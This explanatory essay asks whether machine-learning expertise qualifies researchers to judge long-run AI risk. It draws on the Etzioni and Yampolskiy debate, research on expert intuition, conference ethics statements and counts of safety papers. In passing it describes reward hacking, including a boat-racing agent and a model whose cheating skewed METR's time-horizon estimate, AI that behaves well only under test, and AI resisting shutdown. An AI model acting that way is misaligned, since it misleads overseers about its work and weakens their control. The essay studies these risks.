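# Does expertise in machine learning qualify someone to judge AI safety risks?

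## What would make someone an expert on AI risk?

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) is built with machine learning, in which software adjusts its own behaviour to fit data or improve a score, instead of engineers writing that behaviour line by line. Since the mid-2010s, scientists, executives and philosophers have argued in public over whether such systems could one day endanger humanity as a whole. They have also come to argue over who is qualified to judge. Some hold that the people who build AI know it best and that others should defer to them. Others answer that building a technology and foreseeing its dangers are separate skills, and that years of building may teach very little about the dangers.

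Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, made the builders' case at a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had been debating Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and podcaster, who feared that an arms race would leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence (AI that can outthink humans) safe. According to Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Etzioni walked on stage and argued for three minutes that AI systems were too limited to justify such worry. In Metz's paraphrase, he said the worried people were philosophers, social scientists and writers, "not the researchers who are working on A.I." In Etzioni's own words, the idea was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists.

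People had already been appealing to the real experts for some years by then. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* describes how the standard for who counted as an expert rose. At first, people dismissed the worry as one held by "random Internet crackpots". After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk voiced it, they replied that nobody who really knew the field shared it.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, rejects the inference that people who can build AI are qualified to judge its risks. Under the heading "Wrong Experts" in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), he points out that most AI researchers specialise in a sub-branch such as computer vision, and that "a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert". He adds that somebody can know everything about cement without knowing where a building's emergency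 exits should go. Yampolskiy does not name Etzioni in this passage, but his general argument directly challenges Etzioni's inference.

The cybersecurity analogy shows that expertise does not transfer automatically, but not that it doesn't transfer at all. A security specialist who could not read code would be a poor one. Cybersecurity specialists also find out which defences hold because attackers break into systems every day, and the study of AI catastrophe lacks that kind of feedback. Yampolskiy also likens AI safety researchers to oncologists, whose opinions on cancer we rightly prefer to a lawyer's. But oncologists have experience treating cancer, while nobody has experience dealing with an AI-caused extinction, so the title "AI safety researcher" needs the same scrutiny as the title "AI researcher".

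### The people and the problem

A machine-learning researcher is someone who designs, trains or studies learning systems, in a university or a company, whatever their view of risk. An AI safety researcher is someone whose main work is preventing harm from AI systems. Many people are both. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or work experience in AI and sorted them by their current work: 66.3% chose academic research, 16.3% industry, 9.3% AI safety, and the rest something else. People who did both kinds of work had to choose one category. Their answers also show what they were working on, which is not quite the same as what they know.

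Some AI researchers were already worried about the technology's risks in 2018, so Etzioni's division between worried writers and unworried researchers was too simple. Metz's article reports that DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, already had research groups devoted to AI safety. It also quotes Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, as saying of the powerful systems his field was creating that "we cannot understand their impact". A blog post written in response to the article, *The Need for ML Safety Researchers*, accepted that most machine-learning researchers of the time cared mainly about finding the best new design for some benchmark task (a standard test with a score), and that philosophers did most of the thinking about distant dangers. It called for more people to do safety work with the methods of machine learning, on problems that they could already test.

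Much of that work concerns alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Metz describes a small failure of alignment in a system that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the system for points, and it won them while spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Instrumental convergence is the more speculative claim that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on, because those means help with nearly any goal.

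Long-run risk is the chance that future, more capable AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. It is a narrower subject than "the dangers of AI". Data can settle whether a hiring program discriminates or how often a self-driving car crashes. Someone may be an excellent judge of those questions and a bad judge of long-run risk, or the reverse.

### Four judgements in one

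A number for long-run risk looks like one judgement. It contains at least four, and each belongs to a different kind of knowledge. Very capable systems have to arrive within the period in question. Their goals have to go wrong, in the sense that they pursue something their designers did not intend. The safeguards around them (testing, monitoring, the off switch, the company's own rules, the law) have to fail. And the failure has to grow into a catastrophe, where it might have ended as an expensive accident. Call these arrival, goals, safeguards and escalation. The risk is then a product:

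P(catastrophe) = P(arrival) × P(goals go wrong, given arrival) × P(safeguards fail, given both) × P(escalation, given all three)

Suppose Anna and Boris are both machine-learning researchers who agree about arrival, goals and escalation. The numbers are invented for illustration.

- Anna: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10
- Boris: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.01

Anna thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10%, and Boris thinks it is 1%. They agree that there is a 20% chance that training gives a system dangerous goals, so they could write papers together on how training shapes goals and never discover why their estimates differ. The whole gap comes from the safeguards, where Anna expects 50% of such failures to get through and Boris expects 5%. A listener who finds them equally credible would average those two figures to get 27.5%, which makes the chance of catastrophe 5.5%, well above Boris's estimate.

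Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", any one of which may fail. He is right, and this is why the product is smaller than any of its factors. But each factor already assumes the ones before it, and each can come about in several ways. If a system's goals might go wrong by three independent routes, each with a chance of 0.2, the chance that they go wrong by at least one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. To that extent, Yampolskiy's complaint that sceptics refute one particular pathway and then stop is fair. Splitting the risk into these factors also leaves out the deliberate design of malevolent AI, which he regards as the hardest case for sceptics to answer. The goals factor doesn't apply there, since the system does exactly what its designer wanted, and the remaining question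 is mostly about criminals and governments.

Machine-learning skill helps more with some of the four factors than with others. It helps in judging when advanced AI will arrive, because researchers know what present methods do well and where they get stuck, but the date also depends on investment, chips, electricity and politics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, notes that the researchers surveyed are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting" and may lack knowledge of the non-technical forces at work. Machine-learning skill helps most in judging what goals a system will have, because the question is what training does to a system, though the systems at issue are more capable than any yet trained.

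Judging whether safeguards will work takes more than knowledge of machine learning. That knowledge helps in judging whether a monitoring tool would catch a misbehaving model, but whether a company would act on the alarm with a competitor close behind is a question about how companies behave. The two questions are easy to confuse. Yampolskiy quotes Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, as arguing that people would have to be "extremely talented engineers" to build a robot that pursues its goal at any cost, yet careless enough to leave out the obvious safeguards. That is a claim about the conduct of engineers and the firms that employ them. Yampolskiy disputes it with evidence that is also about conduct, citing the poor security of ordinary software and the user agreements in which its makers disclaim responsibility for whether it works. Neither argument draws on knowledge of neural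 networks, and a historian of industrial accidents might have more to say on the subject than either man.

Machine-learning skill is almost no help in judging escalation, meaning how far a failure would spread through power grids, armed forces or the supply of medicines. People who study those systems are the ones qualified to judge that.

Etzioni has a good defence, though, because a product of probabilities cannot exceed its smallest factor. Somebody who knows that capable systems have almost no chance of arriving can call the whole risk close to zero without an opinion about safeguards or escalation. (Confidence that they will arrive, however great, is not enough to make the risk high.) This seems to have been roughly Etzioni's position. Etzioni (2016) listed the potential risk of superintelligence among the valid concerns about AI, but argued that the available data did not support predictions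 that it was "on the foreseeable horizon". *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that he had missed the point of his main target, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was influential because it explained the problem, not because of its survey data on dates. The two sides were therefore largely arguing about different factors.

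The defence holds only if advanced AI is unlikely to arrive soon, and it relies on researchers' ability to judge what is far off. Anyone who accepts the field's own collective forecast can no longer use it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, that forecast was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047.

### What practice can teach

Researchers who dismiss the risk, and some who fear it, often rely on intuition developed over years of working with the technology. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years studying when experts' intuitions can be trusted. Kahneman was known for showing how badly such intuitions can mislead experts, and Klein for studying fire commanders whose intuitions were superb. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they reported that they had ended up agreeing.

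Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. A fire commander senses that a floor is about to give way because something in the scene matches a pattern from earlier fires, whether or not he can name it. Such intuition requires an environment regular enough to contain reliable cues, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback to learn them. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood test did. Stock pickers do not, because any public cue to a share's future value would already be reflected in its price. Neither do long-range political forecasters, whose task Kahneman and Klein call impossible. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise argue that experience makes someone an expert only where the task is predictable and the feedback is immediate and accurate.

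An expert's confidence is no substitute for this check, because people cannot tell whether their own intuitions come from skill or from rough guesses that feel like skill. The problem is worst when someone has real expertise in only part of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise and consider normal among professionals. For example, auditors may be very good with accounts receivable but much less good at sensing fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Some professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks but only "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous" feedback on their long-term judgements, and they become overconfident about the long term.

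Machine-learning research fits that last description fairly well. A researcher changes a system, trains it, and learns within hours or weeks whether its score improved. Repeating this thousands of times teaches skill. Some of that skill carries over to predicting when more advanced systems will arrive, but only in the short term, because a prediction about next year's systems can be checked next year. A prediction about systems thirty years away can't be corrected this way. Unless technology is more predictable than politics, it belongs with the forecasts that Kahneman and Klein considered hopeless.

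The goals factor is harder to place. Small failures such as the spinning boat are visible and give reliable feedback. But nobody has a run of cases in which a system more capable than its overseers had the wrong goals and they found out afterwards. The feedback might even mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environment" for a setting in which people learn the wrong lessons from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician with a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He tested his hunches by feeling patients' tongues with unwashed hands, and so gave them the disease. Developers would be in a similar position if an AI system had learned to behave well under test, since good results would reassure them whatever its goals were. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems do this, but if they do, more experience of passing tests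 would make a developer's intuition worse.

Companies learn a lot about their safeguards from everyday breaches, but very little about the rare, severe failure that matters here, because they can't tell whether a safeguard that has never been seriously tested is strong or has only held by luck. No one can practise judging whether a failure will escalate to extinction, because extinction does not repeat and a near miss may be hard to recognise.

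Safety researchers may spend more time thinking about these factors, but they get no more feedback on the catastrophic cases than anyone else. By this test, an AI safety researcher's gut feeling that disaster is likely has the same standing as a machine-learning researcher's gut feeling that it is not. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the judgement that comes to mind without deliberate thought. People can also use explicit argument, calculation and experiment to draw conclusions about situations in which nobody has had practice, and outsiders can inspect the steps.

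The psychologist James Shanteau had earlier proposed that competence depends on the task as well as the person. Studies had found that expert chess players and physicists performed impressively and that clinical psychologists performed poorly. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that both sets of findings were right about the people studied. In his theory, competence requires domain knowledge, certain psychological traits, the cognitive skill to make hard decisions, suitable strategies, and a task with the right characteristics. In his review of professions, as Kahneman and Klein summarise it, livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, grain inspectors and insurance analysts did well. Stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

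In Shanteau's theory, the tasks that favour expertise tend to concern things rather than behaviour. They are also stable and repeated, can be broken into smaller problems, and have answers that eventually become known. Improving an image classifier has most of these features, as grain inspection does. Long-run AI risk is closer to intelligence analysis, which has fewer of them. The arrival factor keeps changing, though parts of it can be measured. The goals factor concerns behaviour, and researchers do not fully agree on what it would mean for a program to have a goal. Safeguards can be broken into parts, some of which engineers can test repeatedly by attacking them, but the conduct of the people in charge is as hard to predict as human conduct usually is. Escalation is a single event with no settled method of analysis. Because the theory sorts tasks, a problem's classification can change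 when the task does. If a laboratory staged realistic failures every month and recorded which safeguards caught them, that part of the problem would become more like test piloting, which also favours expertise.

### Doing the work and following the talk

Etzioni also assumed that philosophers and writers, who do not build AI, have little to offer. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to add to a field's work. Interactional expertise is the ability to discuss that work with the people who do it, follow their reasoning and raise points they find worth answering, without being able to do it oneself. Collins had acquired interactional expertise in gravitational-wave physics by spending years among the physicists. Certificates are a poor guide to either kind. Collins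 and Evans discuss the sheep farmers of Cumbria after the Chernobyl accident, who knew things about the grazing of their flocks that the government's scientists needed and did not know.

Once long-run risk comes apart into factors, no single group has contributory expertise in the whole of it.

| Factor | Who can add to the knowledge | What a machine-learning researcher brings by trade |
|---|---|---|
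| Arrival | Machine-learning researchers, chip engineers, economists, forecasters | Contributory expertise on methods, little on investment or politics |
| Goals | Researchers who run alignment experiments, theorists of goal-directed behaviour | Contributory expertise on training, and on alignment only for those who have worked on it |
| Safeguards | Security engineers, students of organisations and accidents, regulators, alignment researchers | Contributory expertise on technical monitoring |
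| Escalation | Specialists in infrastructure, disease, war and disaster response | None |

The table's entries are a judgement, and individuals will differ from their row. Even so, the table changes what we should ask of a philosopher. Yampolskiy reports the objection that leading AI safety researchers do not write code and so cannot judge the risk, and answers that nobody needs to work in a wet laboratory to understand the danger of a pandemic from biological weapons. That seems right about escalation but only half right about goals, because somebody who could not follow a conversation about how training works would have trouble telling a plausible failure from an implausible one. They would need interactional expertise in machine learning, which is far more than casual familiarity with AI but does not require the ability to train a model.

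The same demand applies to people who build AI systems. A machine-learning researcher who has never followed the arguments about alignment lacks interactional expertise in that subject, however eminent they are. When such a researcher calls the risk absurd, they are speaking as an expert in a neighbouring field.

### How an outsider can choose

Most people who need a view on this, including legislators, will not acquire either kind of expertise. When two apparent experts contradict each other, these people cannot check the substance of the claims themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this the novice's problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) and listed five kinds of evidence that laypeople can still use. Each kind can mislead, but each raises questions about the disagreement between Etzioni and Yampolskiy that someone could investigate.

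A layperson who doesn't understand every premise may still notice that one speaker keeps answering the other's objections while the other keeps repeating himself. Goldman thought this a fallible sign, because being quick in debate is a different skill from knowing the subject. For AI, it matters whether the researchers who doubt the risk have studied the case for it, and whether the people who make that case have answered the best objections.

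Non-experts can count how many experts agree. Etzioni's remark was mainly a claim about such a count, which surveys can check. But Goldman showed that more people agreeing counts as further evidence only if they have judged at least partly for themselves. A hundred followers who believe whatever their teacher believes add no evidence beyond the teacher's own opinion. Both sides of the AI debate have a version of this problem, called a selection effect, because people join each group partly on account of their views. People who fear AI are more likely to take up safety work, and people who think it disastrous are less likely to spend a career speeding it up. Anyone using a survey of machine-learning researchers' views on long-run risk therefore needs to consider who answered as well as what they said.

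Credentials such as degrees, posts and prizes reflect how other experts have already judged someone. The four factors matter most in deciding how much weight to give these credentials. A doctorate in machine learning certifies skill at making systems perform, but whether it certifies any understanding of alignment depends on what everyday work in the field teaches and rewards.

Interests are easier for an outsider to see. Yampolskiy argues that AI researchers' careers, funding and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI, and compares them with the tobacco companies that assured the public cigarettes were safe. He does not apply the same test to people who warn about AI risk, whose grants and reputations depend on the risk being real. An interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. To find out how much interests distort judgement, one could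 look at people in comparable positions, such as financiers before the 2008 crisis or scientists in other fields whose own work was dangerous. One could also look at people who speak against their interest, such as staff of AI companies who warn about their employers' product.

The last kind of evidence is a track record. Goldman thought it might be the layperson's best evidence, because a novice who could never have predicted an eclipse can still see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. Some of the dates in researchers' predictions about AI have now passed. Those predictions are mostly about what AI systems would be able to do and when, so they can show who has been good at judging when capabilities would arrive. There is less of a record on safeguards, and none on escalation to human extinction.

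## Does everyday machine-learning work give people a reason to think about alignment?

A typical machine-learning project begins with a number to improve, such as the share of photographs that a program labels correctly or the points it wins in a game. The researcher writes the objective as a loss, which is small when the system does well. Training is a search for the values of the system's adjustable settings, often billions of them, that make the loss smallest. Most of a researcher's skill goes into making that search faster, cheaper or more successful. A researcher can be excellent at this without ever asking the question that concerns alignment, whether people would be happy with a system that reached a very small loss. The answer depends on whether the loss captures what they wanted and on what the system learned while reducing it.

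Critics of the builders' authority turn this into an argument:

1. Most machine-learning work improves a system's score on an objective that somebody has already chosen.
2. A researcher can do that work well without asking whether the objective is safe to pursue.
3. Publications, jobs and promotions go to the people who do it well.
4. People mostly learn what their work demands and what it pays for.
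5. So success in machine learning is little evidence that a person has thought hard about alignment.

This conclusion is no reason to think AI is dangerous. A researcher who has never considered alignment may still be right that the risk is small, but we would learn little from their opinion.

### Attention, reward and motivated denial

People who make this argument often run together three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

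The attention claim is that alignment never comes up in everyday machine-learning work because the work takes the objective as given. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, a Mozilla Foundation profile (2022), reports, for example, that the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane spent her doctorate among people who were immersed in their models and data sets but weren't asking what the data sets contained. If inattention is the full explanation, researchers should be unaware of alignment, not hostile to it. Theorists with no commercial interest should be as silent about it as company staff, and a good explanation, or even a question about it on a form, should be enough to start people thinking.

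According to the reward claim, a researcher may fully understand the danger and still spend her days on something else, because papers, benchmark results and promotions reward performance. If asked to reflect on risk, she would give a brief, dutiful answer. If reviewers or employers began to reward that reflection, her work should change quickly, without anyone having to change her mind.

Motivated denial means that people resist conclusions that threaten their work. If this explains why machine-learning researchers dismiss AI risks, those with more at stake would be more dismissive, so company staff with stock options would dismiss the risks more than tenured professors do. Researchers who heard better explanations of the risks would respond with better excuses. They would also be happy to discuss privacy or bias, which don't threaten their projects, but scornful of any risk that would be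 a reason to stop.

The difference matters when deciding whom to believe. Inattention leaves researchers with uninformed opinions, and denial makes their opinions one-sided. Bad rewards need not make their opinions any worse, but they do make the field's published work a poor guide to what its members think.

### A precaution that doesn't pay

Suppose a researcher could take a precaution that sets her back by 1 unit (a few days' delay, say) and cuts a shared loss by 100. If the benefit is spread equally over 1,000 people, including her, each gains 0.1. She ends up 0.9 worse off, while the other 999 gain 99.9 between them. Economists call harm that falls on people other than those who decide an externality, and she would impose one by doing nothing. If a precaution sets her back by c and brings a total benefit B to N people, it is worth taking for the group whenever c < B, but for her alone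 only when c < B/N. In this example, a precaution that sets her back by between 0.1 and 100 is worthwhile for the group but not for her. If all 1,000 people took a precaution like hers, each would lose 1 and gain 100, yet nobody acting on self-interest alone would start. Critics of bankers' pay before 2008 make much the same complaint.

A little kindness would be enough to escape this trap. If she values other people's gains at just 1% of her own, the precaution is worth 0.1 + 0.01 × 99.9 to her, or about 1.1. That is more than its cost of 1, so she takes it. Most people probably care about strangers at least that much, so selfishness is a weak explanation for skipping the precaution when its benefit is certain. But if she thinks there is only one chance in a hundred that the precaution makes any difference, the total expected benefit falls to 1, and even a perfect altruist would be indifferent.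 Whether she acts now depends on her estimate of that chance, and nobody pays her to get the estimate right.

A small incentive could also fix this. Any credit worth more than 0.9 to her would change her decision, and a conference could provide it by having reviewers score papers higher for careful work on risks.

### The values in highly cited papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known evidence on what the field values. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They covered more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality that the papers presented as a merit. Performance appeared in 96% of papers, generalisation (roughly, doing well on new data) in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty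 in 77%. 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need that the work might serve, and only 4% made a rigorous case that it served one. 98% mentioned no possible harm.

Most of these papers mentioned neither benefits nor harms, which looks more like inattention than denial, since people defending their work would presumably talk up its benefits. Still, 32% mentioned a societal need and only 2% a possible harm. Introductions are meant to explain why a project is worth doing, which accounts for some of the gap but probably not all of it.

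The study is a limited measure of what researchers think, because conference papers are short, highly cited ones are not typical, and the sample stops in 2019. Some papers, such as one on faster arithmetic, may have had no harms worth mentioning. The study also counted mentions of any social harm, so biased hiring software would have counted, and its figures don't cover alignment separately.

In her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane explains how rewards shape machine-learning research. Reviewers want novelty, but they mostly recognise it in new techniques and seldom in work that criticises or repairs old research. Researchers have therefore kept testing their systems on the same data sets for years, in some cases after the data sets' creators had withdrawn them over ethical problems. Birhane also mentions more direct pressure from Google, which asked its researchers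 to avoid "casting its technology in a negative light". But a researcher who obeys such an instruction from her employer may still privately believe everything she leaves out.

Birhane and colleagues also list some common replies to questions about the social consequences of machine learning, including that long-term effects are too hard to predict and that sociological effects lie outside researchers' expertise. Both replies may be sincere and reasonable, but a researcher who gives them cannot very well also claim to know, from the same career, that the long-run risk is negligible.

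### When conferences asked about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS came close to testing the attention claim when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The stakes for authors were low. According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), the conference did not reject papers solely because of their statements. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, though, and the conference sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. It rejected four and accepted seven on condition of changes.

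In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. About 10% of papers had statements that effectively opted out, such as "Not applicable". The rate was 25% for theory papers, but theorists wrote something for the other 75% even though the conference had told them they could skip the exercise. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on the model's social effects.

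Most people who were asked to think about harm did write about it, as the attention claim predicts, but they did not write much. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one. So little effort is about what one would expect when a task is compulsory but doing it well brings no reward. Some of those who supported the requirement did say that the thinking involved was the most valuable part.

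This evidence gives less support to motivated denial. Denial should have made company papers opt out more often than academic ones, but 7% of papers written entirely by company researchers opted out, compared with 11% of purely academic ones. Only eight company papers opted out, though, and a company can write a fluent statement that concedes nothing. The statements did lean positive, using synonyms of "positive" 4.6 times on average and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, a measure that Ashurst and colleagues call crude.

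In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample of 300 statements by theme. According to Ashurst and colleagues, bias came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, and the environment and interpretability in 10% each. Loss of human control is not on that list. Selective denial could explain this pattern, since researchers can acknowledge the listed harms without giving up the research. Inattention could explain it equally well, because those harms had been in the news for years and a busy author would think of them first.

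NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022), the conference then encouraged a statement on negative impacts but didn't require one, though it could now reject a paper on ethical grounds. By 2024 the checklist asked whether the paper discussed positive and negative impacts. Authors could answer "NA" if they explained why their work had no societal impact, according to the wording reproduced in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024).

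Two recent studies of language-processing conferences show that whether authors discuss risks and limitations depends heavily on the rules. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) examined 1,809 checklists from the main track of EMNLP 2025 and found that over half of authors disregarded the question about potential risks, though they complied more with the questions on reproducibility. EMNLP and its sister conference ACL also require a section on a paper's limitations, and *What Limits Us?* (2026) found that only 95 papers from 2022 to 2025, or 0.6%, lacked one. Presumably the authors who wrote about limitations were no more thoughtful than those who skipped the question on risks, but were following a firmer rule. This is good evidence for the reward claim, although requiring a section doesn't guarantee that anyone thought hard while writing it.

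### How much research is about safety

If nothing in ordinary machine-learning work led people to safety research, the field should have stayed as tiny as it was at the start. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, used a deliberately broad definition of safety research and counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

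Two newer counts, from 2026, cover only leading conferences and use a narrower definition of safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers three conferences and 55,794 papers. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers ten conferences and 69,290 papers.

| Year | Safety papers at three conferences | Safety papers at ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
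| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | no count |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), before NeurIPS | no count |

The close agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the two counts share many papers and both used language models from DeepSeek to sort them by title and abstract. But Silva and Oduro repeated the sorting on a sample with an unrelated model, and the two models' decisions about which papers to keep for closer reading matched 98% of the time.

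Growth on this scale counts against the strong form of the attention claim, because by 2025 a researcher at one of these conferences would have had some trouble avoiding the subject. Most of the new work also came from elsewhere in machine learning, not from the small group of dedicated safety organisations. The LessWrong post found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 from 2026. It estimates that its method missed about 10% of links, which is too few to change this conclusion.

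The rewards for safety work may also be better than critics suppose. By ETO's figures, the average safety article had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article. A few famous papers can raise an average, and a young researcher cannot count on writing one, but the gap hardly suggests that the field punishes interest in safety. It also means that the claim about rewards applies to safety researchers. Some may have learned that alarming results get noticed, and some rely on grants. The funder Open Philanthropy is acknowledged in 120 of the safety papers in the LessWrong count.

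In Silva and Oduro's count, 72% of safety papers fall into three areas: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training (teaching it to follow instructions and preferences). Only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, concern control of untrustworthy systems, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. In the LessWrong post's count, the same four topics account for 101 of 2,328 papers, or 4.3%. The share depends heavily on who classifies the papers, but it is small in both counts.

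Silva and Oduro also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of papers on AI ethics. Researchers seem to have taken up safety mostly where they could write the kind of paper they already knew how to publish, with a benchmark and a score to beat. We would expect this if the reward claim is right. But part of the explanation is that much safety research appears in reports, preprints and blog posts that neither count includes.

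### Krueger's explanation

In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, David Krueger gives a different account of why researchers neglected the risk. Before deep learning took off in 2012, he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical".

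According to Krueger, several waves of hype had come to nothing by 2012, and most AI researchers had settled for particular tasks such as self-driving cars and stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. When people outside the field took up the old worry, he says, researchers were too quick to treat them as ignorant and the worry as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments. He adds that the concern is easy to dismiss in a field that settles disputes by experiment, because no safe experiment can establish whether an AI system would really kill everyone.

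Krueger's account overlaps with the attention claim, since both describe people who don't ask the question, but they give different causes. If daily work causes the neglect, it should last as long as people are optimising given objectives. If the cause is a memory of failed hype, the neglect should fade as the generation that remembers it retires and as success starts to look possible, even if the work and its rewards stay the same. The jump in safety's share between 2023 and 2024, just after chatbots had made general-purpose AI a normal topic of conversation, fits Krueger's account. But the rewards were also changing then, because companies now needed models that followed instructions and funders were paying for safety research, so the counts can't separate the two explanations. A survey comparing researchers in similar jobs who entered the field before and after 2012 would be a better test.

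Krueger draws on his own experience to explain why other researchers are not worried, and he is worried himself. His earlier attitude is still instructive, because he knew the arguments but set them aside, trusting that somebody else had answered them. If many of his colleagues did the same, their consensus reflected far fewer independent judgements than the number of researchers who shared it.

### The engineers' answer

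A practising engineer could object that the argument's second premise is out of date. Reward hacking is now a common problem, and nobody can improve a system's performance for long without asking whether the score measures what they wanted. OpenAI's spinning boat was an early case. A more consequential one comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anything from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust, but the top of that range is about 24 times the bottom, so anyone who wants to know how good the model is must first decide what counts as doing the task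 honestly. Engineers therefore face a small alignment problem in the course of ordinary performance work.

Commercial pressure works in the same direction, because a coding assistant that fakes its test results will lose customers. Suppose customers bear only 2 of the shared loss of 100 and would pay that much to avoid it. The precaution then costs its maker 1 and earns 2, so the maker has a reason to take it even without altruism. The market rewards precautions only against harms that customers can notice and that fall on them, so it gives makers no such reason to protect bystanders or to prevent faults that nobody discovers until long after the sale.

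Some people who work on AI risk have found this argument persuasive. In 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed four people who expected safety to be solved more or less "by default": the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Adam Gleave and Rohin Shah, and the economist Robin Hanson. AI Impacts had sought out optimists, so the interviews don't show how common optimism is. Shah wrote in his newsletter that the four found the traditional arguments for AI risk fairly unconvincing and thought sudden leaps in capability unlikely. They also expected the problem to become easier once there was more evidence about powerful systems, and they expected ordinary machine-learning researchers to try to fix it as that evidence came in.

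Gleave thought that researchers were not yet working on safety because it seemed premature, and said he would worry less if more of them took up relevant problems unprompted. Since then, safety's share of papers at the three conferences has risen from 0.3% to 8.3%, mostly because of people outside the safety organisations. The optimists deserve credit for predicting this, though their prediction was about how much work researchers would do, not whether it would succeed. They were also optimistic only in relative terms, since Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 10% if people focused on the long-term future made no extra effort. He was far from treating the worry as a fringe argument.

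Shah and Krueger disagree about what people will do once they recognize the danger. Shah reasons that moving slightly faster than a competitor brings a little more power and a little more risk of extinction, which is a bad trade for each competitor as well as for the world. Krueger thinks many people would deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, that 1% chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths, nearly all of them among people other than those who chose to deploy the system. Shah's argument assumes that competitors believe in the risk, and he says he would worry more if some of them did not by the time powerful systems existed. Motivated denial therefore matters even to an optimist, because developers who have talked themselves out of believing in the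 risk would consider only the benefits of deployment.

### Faults that stay hidden

Shah identified a likely point of disagreement: he expects the field to solve the problems it sees, while others expect patches that stop working as systems grow more capable. A commenter on his summary took the pessimistic side, describing a strong culture in machine learning of applying random fixes until something seems to work. This approach can be reasonable when a fault is visible, because the engineer soon sees whether a fix has worked, and it has probably produced many useful techniques.

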